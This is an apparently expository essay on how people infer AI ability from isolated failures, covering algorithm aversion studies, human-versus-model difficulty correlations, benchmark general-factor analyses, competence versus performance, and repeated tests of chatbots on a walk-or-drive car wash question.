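People also judge other systems by one system's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about software that governments use to calculate benefits. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care allowance fell from 56 hours to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong. The average was 5.32 for another algorithm and 4.84 for another person. People with a background in computing showed a similar gap.

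Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as largely alike and other people as varied. In a further study, participants rated the algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people doing it (4.46). Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no detectable difference, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain it.

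The researchers then tried to change the belief by telling some participants that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Participants who weren't told this expected more failures from another algorithm than from another person, with averages of 5.28 and 4.39. Among those who were told, the averages were 4.64 and 4.45, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the gap came from a general dislike of algorithms, it should have remained. But telling participants that the algorithms have little in common is close to telling them not to generalise, so their compliance isn't very surprising.

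The studies don't establish that the participants were wrong to generalise. Benefit systems from different suppliers may well have different faults. Leading chatbots have more in common, and when four of them give the same wrong answer about a car wash, it is reasonable to suspect that a fifth would too. Generalising from old systems to new ones is riskier. Someone who thinks of "AI" as one thing may assume that a 2026 model makes the same mistake as a 2024 model, and so miss any improvement. This is a guess, because Longoni and colleagues tested generalisation between states, not between generations of a system.

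### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can lose trust in a machine even when it does nothing silly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants made forecasts, such as predicting from business students' applications how well they would do. In the first study, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

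The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver shrugs off choosing a slow route but stops trusting a GPS that chooses one.

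Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received a second estimate, and guessed again. Some believed that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. It was 163 pounds in both cases, one pound below the true weight. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

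$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for advice from other people. People also favoured the algorithm's advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

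Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. First, the people guessing weights hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier studies, too, participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Second, many participants in the aversion studies were choosing between a model and their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. Appreciation weakened when Logg and colleagues offered that choice. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

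People often start with high expectations of a machine and then judge it much more harshly once it makes a mistake. Consistent with this, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of the predictions about people. A single failure disproves such a prediction, however good the system is.

There are exceptions. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. Longoni and colleagues cite a study by Berger and others (2021) in which people didn't lose extra trust in an algorithm after a mistake if it could learn. So people might also forgive a chatbot's mistakes if they expect it to improve.

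### Deciding what to hand over

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people act on distorted beliefs about AI by splitting some of their mathematics questions into an easier and a harder set. People succeeded on 78% of the easier questions and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a question to a person or to the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who would answer ten more questions of each kind.

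| Final choice | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for the hard questions only | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy questions only | 8.9 |

In this experiment, 59 participants saw an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, while the other 58 saw a "black box" with no human touches. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for the hard questions (55% compared with 73%). Participants were apparently more likely to assume that an AI good at hard questions must be good at easy ones when it seemed more human.

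This evidence is suggestive at best. An earlier and larger sample of 309 people also used the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they didn't make the best choice any more often. Dreyfuss and Raux decided that many of them hadn't realised which set was harder for people, and ran the experiment again with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the first results. They had also chosen the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible, so the experiment can't show whether overuse is more common than underuse. With these rates, never using the AI would have been a much worse mistake than using it for everything, losing 4.3 successes out of 20 rather than 1.2.

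### Judging a system that keeps improving

Nearly all these participants judged an unchanging system in a single sitting, often from one or two answers. The experiments therefore tested how people judge a system's level of ability, and provide little evidence about how they judge its rate of progress over years. Dreyfuss and Raux consider improvement over time, but in a mathematical model where a firm learns about AI by using it. The firm is certain that the human difficulty scale applies to AI and that AI has a single level of ability.

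Suppose people still succeed at 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, and an AI succeeds at 40% of both. The firm should use the AI for the hard tasks only. It tries this, sees the AI beat people, and concludes that the AI is more able than they are. It then gives the AI the easy tasks too, where the AI does much worse than people. If the firm estimates ability with the Rasch formula, only total successes count, and the AI's two rates add up to 80, compared with 101 for people. The firm now concludes that the AI is less able and stops using it for everything, including the hard tasks, where it did better than people. The firm then sees no more of the AI's results, so nothing corrects its opinion.

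If the AI's success rate rises steadily from 0% to 100% on both kinds of task, the firm should start using it for hard tasks at 23% and for easy ones at 78%. With its mistaken belief, the firm can't settle on using the AI at all until the success rate passes 50.5%, the human average. Above that rate, it can settle on using the AI for everything, even though people remain better at the easy tasks until 78%. Human projection first delays adoption and then causes overuse. An outsider who watched only the firm's behaviour would see it switch suddenly from using no AI to using it for every task, even though the technology had improved at a constant pace.

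Real firms are less isolated than this, because they can read about other firms' results. The experiments also suggest that many people don't apply the human scale so rigidly, since even with Morgan, more than half of the participants settled on the mixed choice that the model rules out. The theory predicts the delay followed by overuse, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

The age of the systems also affects what the results mean now. Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 as it stood in August 2023, and the strongest model that Vafa and colleagues scored was GPT-4. The other experiments on aversion, appreciation and government services didn't involve chatbots. If a newer model answered nearly all of the 414 questions correctly and people's predictions stayed as they were in 2023, participants would underestimate the model at every difficulty, by about 10 points on the easiest questions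 and about 35 on the hardest, so their errors would no longer cancel out.

People's predictions may have changed since then. Vafa and colleagues expected that people might generalise differently as they came to understand language models better, and recommended collecting new judgements over time. A replication with a 2026 model would need new predictions from people as well as new answers from the model.

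## Whether failures on easy tasks track general ability

Anyone who infers low ability from a failure on an easy task assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines and people, and that a system that is bad at one kind of task tends to be bad at others. People often cite evidence for one assumption as if it supported both, but either could be true without the other. The order of difficulty might be very different for machines than for people, while the best system at puzzles is still the best at law and chemistry. Or the sums and translations that are hard for people might also be hard for machines, while the systems that are best at sums are no better than the rest at translation.

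On current evidence, the items that are hard for machines only partly overlap with those that are hard for people, but systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

### Do machines and people find the same items hard?

Results range from a strong link to none. Dreyfuss and Raux found almost none for ChatGPT 3.5, but a recent test with Dutch word puzzles found a clear one. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of one word. For *advocaat*, the clues describe a football coach, a drink and a lawyer. To compare people with machines, van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles, of which 54% were right. They then grouped the puzzles by how many of the three answers were correct:

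| Correct human answers | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people got wrong. That looks like a break with human difficulty, but it is roughly what the ability model predicts for a very able solver. The Rasch formula can be rearranged so that the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty:

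$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

The gap in log-odds between the easiest and hardest groups therefore shows how much they differ in difficulty for a given model. It is about 2.1 for GPT-4.1 and 2.0 for Sol. Human difficulty affected Sol's results about as much as the older model's, but Sol was more able overall. The group averages only approximate the formula, and the pattern was less regular among the weakest models. For example, Mistral 7B solved 3.5% of the puzzles that nobody got right and 1.9% of those that two people solved.

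Three answers per puzzle also give only a rough measure of how hard each puzzle is for people. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, all three people would still have missed about 19 of them by chance. Some of the 43 were therefore probably no harder than average, and the true link may be stronger than the table shows.

The link between what people and models find difficult was weaker in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, where players make as many words as they can from seven letters. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles and tested three families of language models in 39 configurations. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model. A value of 1 means that people and models put the words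 in the same order of difficulty, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

Some words that almost every player found were missing from almost every model's list. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the model configurations missed it. The results for "papa" and "illicit" were similar. Tuck and Verma suggest that models avoid unusual letter patterns, though they didn't test this. The 94% figure is weak evidence about strong models, because 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, and the best of those found only 23% of the words, while GPT-5-mini found up to 68%. The players could also use hints.

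Models and people can agree closely on how a small set of categories ranks by difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested seven kinds of confusing sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," where it is not stated that the man hunted the deer. People saw each sentence one word at a time and answered 28% of the questions correctly. Larger models tended to agree more with people on which kinds were harder. The highest correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose ranking differed from people's only in the order of two pairs of neighbours. But seven items are very few, and this was the best result among many models.

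In the same experiment, most models of middling strength did worse on a confusing sentence than on a plainer version of it, as people do, but some of the strongest models did equally well on both. More thinking time raised GPT-5's average on the confusing sentences from about 66% to 89%. Once a model rarely fails, there are few failures left to predict from what people find difficult.

The strongest evidence against a link between what people find difficult and what models find difficult comes from marking schoolwork. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. Models were no closer to the human marks on questions where human markers agreed with one another than on questions where they didn't. Some questions that were easiest for human markers were hardest for the models. But there were only ten questions,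 and the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so there could still be a modest link in either direction. Disagreement between markers is also not the same as failure, since markers may disagree because the marking guide is vague, even if none of them finds the work difficult.

Other researchers have used difficulty ratings or similar measures, again with mixed results. In *RIDE* (2025), 35 models answered 2,000 mathematics questions with difficulty levels meant for human solvers. Accuracy fell as the levels rose (rank correlation −0.52). But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which covers several benchmarks, most human-based measures had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, some correlations were negative.

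The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Where they counted how often people failed, as in the word puzzles and the confusing sentences, they mostly found a positive link. Even then, the link can be hard to detect with few items. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test with 18 problems in which only one combination of model and prompt had a statistically significant correlation with human accuracy (0.53). That combination used the smallest model, not the most accurate one. Since the researchers tried several combinations, the result could easily be due to chance.

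Models may also share their own scale of difficulty. Tuck and Verma found that models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (0.46) more than any model agreed with people about which words were hard. The comparison is rough, because averaging over whole puzzles removes noise that remains in results for single words. Similarly, in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), more than 20 models estimated how hard questions would be for students, and their estimates converged on one another rather than on the students' results. But this study tested how well models judge difficulty for students, and a model may misjudge which questions students find hard and still find the same ones hard itself.

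### Easy for people does not mean safe

Models can fail easy questions even if they generally do worse on questions that people find harder. The best-known demonstration is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

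Models were less accurate on questions that people find harder, and the correlations were high in almost every case. Yet models made mistakes at almost every difficulty level, even the easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

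Someone who tested the models only on easy questions would have seen little difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and missed most of the improvement. The same results also support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that there was no area where users could safely stop checking the models' answers. These models are now old, but Sol still failed about 5% of the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved.

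### Are systems that are better at one thing better at others?

Testing whether failures on easy tasks track general ability requires scores for many systems on many benchmarks, so comparing tasks isn't enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, using models that have taken both. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model that ranks high in coding therefore usually ranks high in mathematics too.

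Researchers use methods such as principal component analysis to look for a general factor, a single dimension behind such correlations. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that scored higher on any one benchmark tended to score higher on the component.

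One of those benchmarks, SimpleBench, consists of trick questions about everyday situations that people generally find easier than language models do. Its weight was 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. SimpleBench scores therefore tracked the general factor about as well as scores in advanced mathematics did. This is good evidence that failures on questions people find easy are not always irrelevant quirks. However, the analysis may overstate the general factor. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using models with similar results elsewhere, which may make the table look more regular than it is.

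The general factor may be stronger in language models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

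Part of that difference comes from the tests. Scores from short tests taken by tired people contain more random error, which pushes correlations down. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by a figure for the tests' reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, where 1 means no random error. The median reliability was 0.97 for the language model tests. For the human tests, Ilić and Gignac put it at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The correction raises the human average to about 0.61 and the language model average to 0.75.

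The 12 tests were also rather similar, and none involved spatial reasoning. When people take only verbal tests, the average correlation between their scores is 0.55 to 0.60, or about 0.74 after the same correction, which is almost the same as for the models. These results are good evidence that scores correlate at least as strongly in language models as in people, but weak evidence that they correlate more strongly.

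### How release dates inflate the correlations

If the sample includes both old and new models, almost any two benchmarks will correlate. Models from 2019 were bad at nearly everything that models from 2025 did well, so the newer models would score higher on most tests. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks both rise steadily over time, and that whatever else affects one score has nothing to do with the other. The correlation between them is then the product of each benchmark's correlation with the release date:

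$$r_{xy} = r_{xt}\, r_{yt}$$

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that release date accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlations with date are the square roots of these, about 0.69 and 0.85. Because scores on both benchmarks rise with release date, they would have a correlation of 0.58 even if skill at one had nothing to do with skill at the other.

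Krakauer then removed the trend by comparing each of 19 models' scores with the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations among five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, whereas they would have been close to zero if release dates explained everything. The lowest, 0.47, was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. A model that is unusually good for its date on one benchmark therefore tends to be unusually good on others, though 19 models is a small sample.

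Differences in model size can have the same effect as differences in release date. Most of Ilić and Gignac's models appeared within a few months of each other, but they ranged from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over 100 billion. Larger models did better overall, with a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor. The 0.73 average is therefore partly due to tiny models doing badly at most things. An observer comparing the leading chatbots from a single month should expect lower correlations than any of these.

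The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began selling models trained to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group had only four models, far too few to establish a decline.

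Removing the trend suits a comparison of systems released at about the same time, but the trend itself also needs explaining. Epoch AI offers two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

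If the deep explanation is right, a surprising failure may mean that the model is weak in the general ability its other skills depend on, whereas under the contingent explanation it may mean only that the developer hasn't worked on that kind of task. Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in the second component, though that component was only borderline statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored high on it because they were relatively good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

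### Tasks that break a single scale

Nearly all these correlations come from comparing models with other models. A single scale of ability works much less well when it includes people. Non-specialists with a good general education score 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% they would get by guessing, while the best model scores about 95%. On VPCT, a set of simple visual physics puzzles, most people score nearly perfectly and many models do much worse.

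A single level of ability can't explain both results, because the more able test-taker should do at least as well on both tests. Differences in difficulty between the tests can't explain them either, because the test-takers' order reverses from one test to the other.

In the late summer of 2026, researchers tackled this problem by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. They added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. When they tried to keep a single scale, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then replaced the scale with four skills. The expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $j$ became:

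$$E_{ij} = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{jk}\theta_{ik} - b_j\right)}}$$

Each test-taker has four abilities $\theta_{ik}$, and each benchmark has four weights $a_{jk}$ that set how much it depends on each skill. As before, $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $c_j$ is the score from guessing. A test-taker can make up for a weak skill with a strong one, but only on benchmarks that give weight to the strong one, so a model can be far ahead of most people on GPQA Diamond and behind them on VPCT. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

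The researchers named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the leading models scored above every human group, though these benchmarks reward wide recall more than research ability. On long computer tasks, they were roughly level with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, which the researchers called fluid intelligence, the best models were probably above the average person but below experts. The fourth skill covered older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the latest models, so the human lead there means little.

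These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without added assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills. The researchers therefore assumed that newer models in a family are usually better than older ones, and that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. The second assumption presupposes a version of the ability model for the human groups. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

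### Does one skill predict similar skills in AI?

Mitchell argues that being good at one task often predicts being good at similar tasks for people, but not for AI. If this claim is about how AI systems compare with one another, benchmark correlations contradict it. The median correlation between benchmarks in the same field is 0.79, and even after adjusting for test reliability, models' scores correlate at least as strongly as people's do.

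Mitchell's examples suggest a different claim, about what one system can do. In one example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picks over three days, they added that five were "a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, but in 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

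Correlations between systems' scores can't detect this kind of weakness if all the systems share it. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the original problems, and 50%, 40% and 30% when the irrelevant details are added. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly because every model drops by the same amount, but anyone who expected the best model to score 90% on the altered problems would be off by 40 points.

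A search for a general factor can also miss a weakness that models share. The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks by the skills they require, points out that a skill nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, can't explain differences between them and so won't appear as a factor. If all models have similar strengths and weaknesses compared with people, one factor could describe the differences between models very well even though all of them are jagged. So the team goes too far when it argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged.

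The team's own results test Mitchell's claim better because they concern individual systems. The team defined 18 skills in advance, such as attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and rated how much of each skill a question requires. It then built a profile of each model's skills from its results on questions requiring different amounts of each skill, and used the profile to predict which questions from new kinds of task the model would answer correctly. When comparing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

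These models' success on a task was therefore fairly predictable from their success on other tasks that needed the same skills. Mitchell is right that people can't safely assume a model will handle a reworded problem because it handled the original. But the stronger claim that one skill doesn't predict similar ones in AI is wrong for ranking models against each other and too strong for individual models. The results don't settle whether AI is less predictable than people, because that would require the same kind of test on people. The models were also from early 2025 or earlier.

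### When an easy failure is evidence of a system's rank

An AI system's failure on a task is evidence that it ranks low among AI systems if weaker systems fail that task more often than stronger ones. How hard the task is for humans doesn't directly matter. The strength of the evidence follows from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier worked example.

On the Dutch puzzles, the everyday intuition works for machines too, and failing an easy puzzle is stronger evidence of a weaker system than failing a hard one. Suppose an unnamed system is equally likely to be Gemma or Sol. On puzzles that all three people solved, Gemma failed 44.2% of the time and Sol 4.7%, so one failure raises the probability that the system is Gemma to 90%. On puzzles that no person solved, the failure rates were 78.7% and 27.5%, so one failure raises it only to 74%.

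By contrast, missing the word "data" in the Spelling Bee is weak evidence of low general ability. Since 94% of the configurations missed it, even the stronger half must have missed it at least 88% of the time. Missing it can therefore raise the probability that a configuration belongs to the weaker half from 50% to at most 53%. Finding the word would be much more informative. Similarly, if four leading chatbots all failed the car wash question early in 2026, that failure can't help anyone rank them.

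Easy questions may distinguish between systems only when many are scored together. SimpleBench's weight in the general factor applies to a score over many questions, and two systems with the same score may fail different ones. On the car wash benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared the failures of 12 models and found that the five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Its mistakes may have been unusual, but two models' failures will also overlap little if one fails far less often.

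How much a failure on an easy task indicates about general ability also depends on which systems are being compared. When the models span several years, failing a question that newer ones have learned to answer is good evidence that a model is old, and old models tend to be worse at most things. The same failure is weaker evidence of low general ability among models released in the same month, because they don't differ in age.

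A system's rank among other systems also doesn't show how it compares with people. If every leading system fails a question that almost everybody can answer, they are all worse than people at that question, but the failure doesn't change which of them is best. If only one fails, it may be the weakest of the group and still outscore most people on the whole benchmark.

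## How to find out what a single failure shows

Most people who hear that an AI "can't even do X" have only one screenshot as evidence, showing what one system did once. How much they can infer about the system's other abilities depends on why it failed, and a few simple checks can often narrow down the cause.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is what they can do under suitable conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but one who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

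In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to the strange mistakes of machines. Psychologists had already faced the same problem with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies stared longer, as if surprised, when researchers showed them objects floating without support, so they did know something about gravity and lacked only the hand control to show it.

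Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. The examples involve programs that label images.

- Give the machine human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change, yet a program labels it a dog. When researchers made the programs view images through a simulated human retina, the alterations that still fooled them made the cat look doglike to people too.
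- Give people the machine's limits. Programs labelled some abstract patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each of them. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a certain size, when they abruptly fail. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had picked the patches to suit people. With patches picked to suit the programs, the programs failed abruptly too.

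A fair test can also confirm a failure. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found no unfairness in the test that explained this and concluded that the difference was deep. That conclusion applies only to some designs and training methods. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks might not need the feedback mechanisms that earlier researchers had suggested were necessary for visual reasoning.

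Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models and describe three things that can hide competence: irrelevant demands in the test, too little computation, and interference between processes inside the model. For example, researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often do better on the second test, because it doesn't also require an explicit judgement about grammar. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount successes rather than to excuse failures.

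Some linguists reject the distinction for these systems. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle deeply nested sentences. The evidence is against this as a general rule, since extra thinking time greatly improved GPT-5's results on confusing sentences. For nested sentences, Millière and Rathkopf cite a test in which models matched or outperformed people once their prompts included a few examples. In the original comparison, only the people had received instructions and training.

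A better objection is that "suitable conditions" can be defined too broadly. With enough help, almost any system will get almost any question right, so no failure would be evidence that it lacks an ability. The help must therefore not contain the answer.

### What the user gets

A practical reply to Firestone is that users see only a system's performance. Someone who walks to the car wash on a chatbot's advice gains nothing from learning that a different prompt would have produced the right answer.

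In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as handling customer service requests. They used 14 models released over 18 months and ran each task five times with the instructions reworded. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again under identical conditions.

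How much this matters depends on the user. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a formula from the study of ordinary software:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

A user's failure rate depends on $P(x)$, how often they make request $x$, and $F(x)$, which is 1 if the system fails at that request and 0 if it doesn't. Two people using the same system can therefore have very different failure rates. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A list of bugs or embarrassing screenshots shows that $F(x)$ is 1 for some requests, but not how often anyone makes them.

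Performance matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a system today. Competence matters more to someone judging what a better prompt, product or next version could bring out, and so to anyone judging progress. Six checks help with both:

1. Which model and version was it?
2. How often does it fail over repeated attempts?
3. Does rewording the question change the result?
4. Does the interface withhold something the task needs?
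5. Would people also slip?
6. Do later models still fail?

Researchers have studied the car wash question closely enough to take it through all six.

### Which model, and how often?

In the original question, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model this question once in February 2026, through a service run by the software company Opper. Forty-two chose walking and 11 chose driving.

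The answer depended heavily on the model's version. Of the nine Claude models, only Opus 4.6 chose driving. Of OpenAI's 12, only GPT-5 did, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 chose walking. A report that "ChatGPT got it wrong" is therefore incomplete without the version, especially as many people use older free models. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. Only some of Wunderlich's results fit that explanation. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times and the ordinary version never, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

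Over those ten tries, five models were always right, 33 were never right, and 15 were somewhere in between. Perplexity's Sonar, which had passed the single test, failed every time. GLM-4.7, which had failed it, was right six times out of ten. Across all the models, 20% of the repeated answers were correct, compared with 21% in the single run. Asking once gave a good estimate of how often these models failed as a group, but was misleading about several individual models.

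Ten tries still leave a lot of room for luck. If a model gives the same result $n$ times in a row, the chance of the opposite result on any one try could still plausibly be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A model that is right ten times out of ten could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. With any higher rate, it would get all ten right less than 5% of the time. For a hundred correct answers in a row, the limit is 3%. The same limits apply to the success rate of a model that is wrong every time, so it might still succeed occasionally.

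Screenshots also have a selection problem that a planned test avoids. If 10,000 people ask a chatbot a question that it gets wrong 1% of the time, about a hundred of them will have a funny mistake to post, and few of the others will post anything.

### Does rewording change the result?

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study of seven models whose inner workings are public, so they could read the probability of each answer directly. They worded the car wash question in six ways, this time with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven models favoured walking under every wording, so the failure did not depend on a particular phrasing. The same six also did badly when the errand was filling the tank at a nearby petrol station or replacing a flat tyre.

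The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. They measured how strongly a model favoured walking at distance $d$:

$$s(d) = \ln P(\text{walk}) - \ln P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, but lower:

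$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The average shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. Even the smallest shift cuts the odds of "walk" about sevenfold, so the purpose of the trip did affect the answer. At short distances, the preference for walking outweighed this effect. The six models switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

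The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time, but its curve had the same shape as the others'. It only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, it was right once in ten tries. Wunderlich used a shorter distance and asked for written reasoning, while Li and colleagues read the probabilities without letting the model write anything first. An observer could report that this model passes or that it fails, depending on the test.

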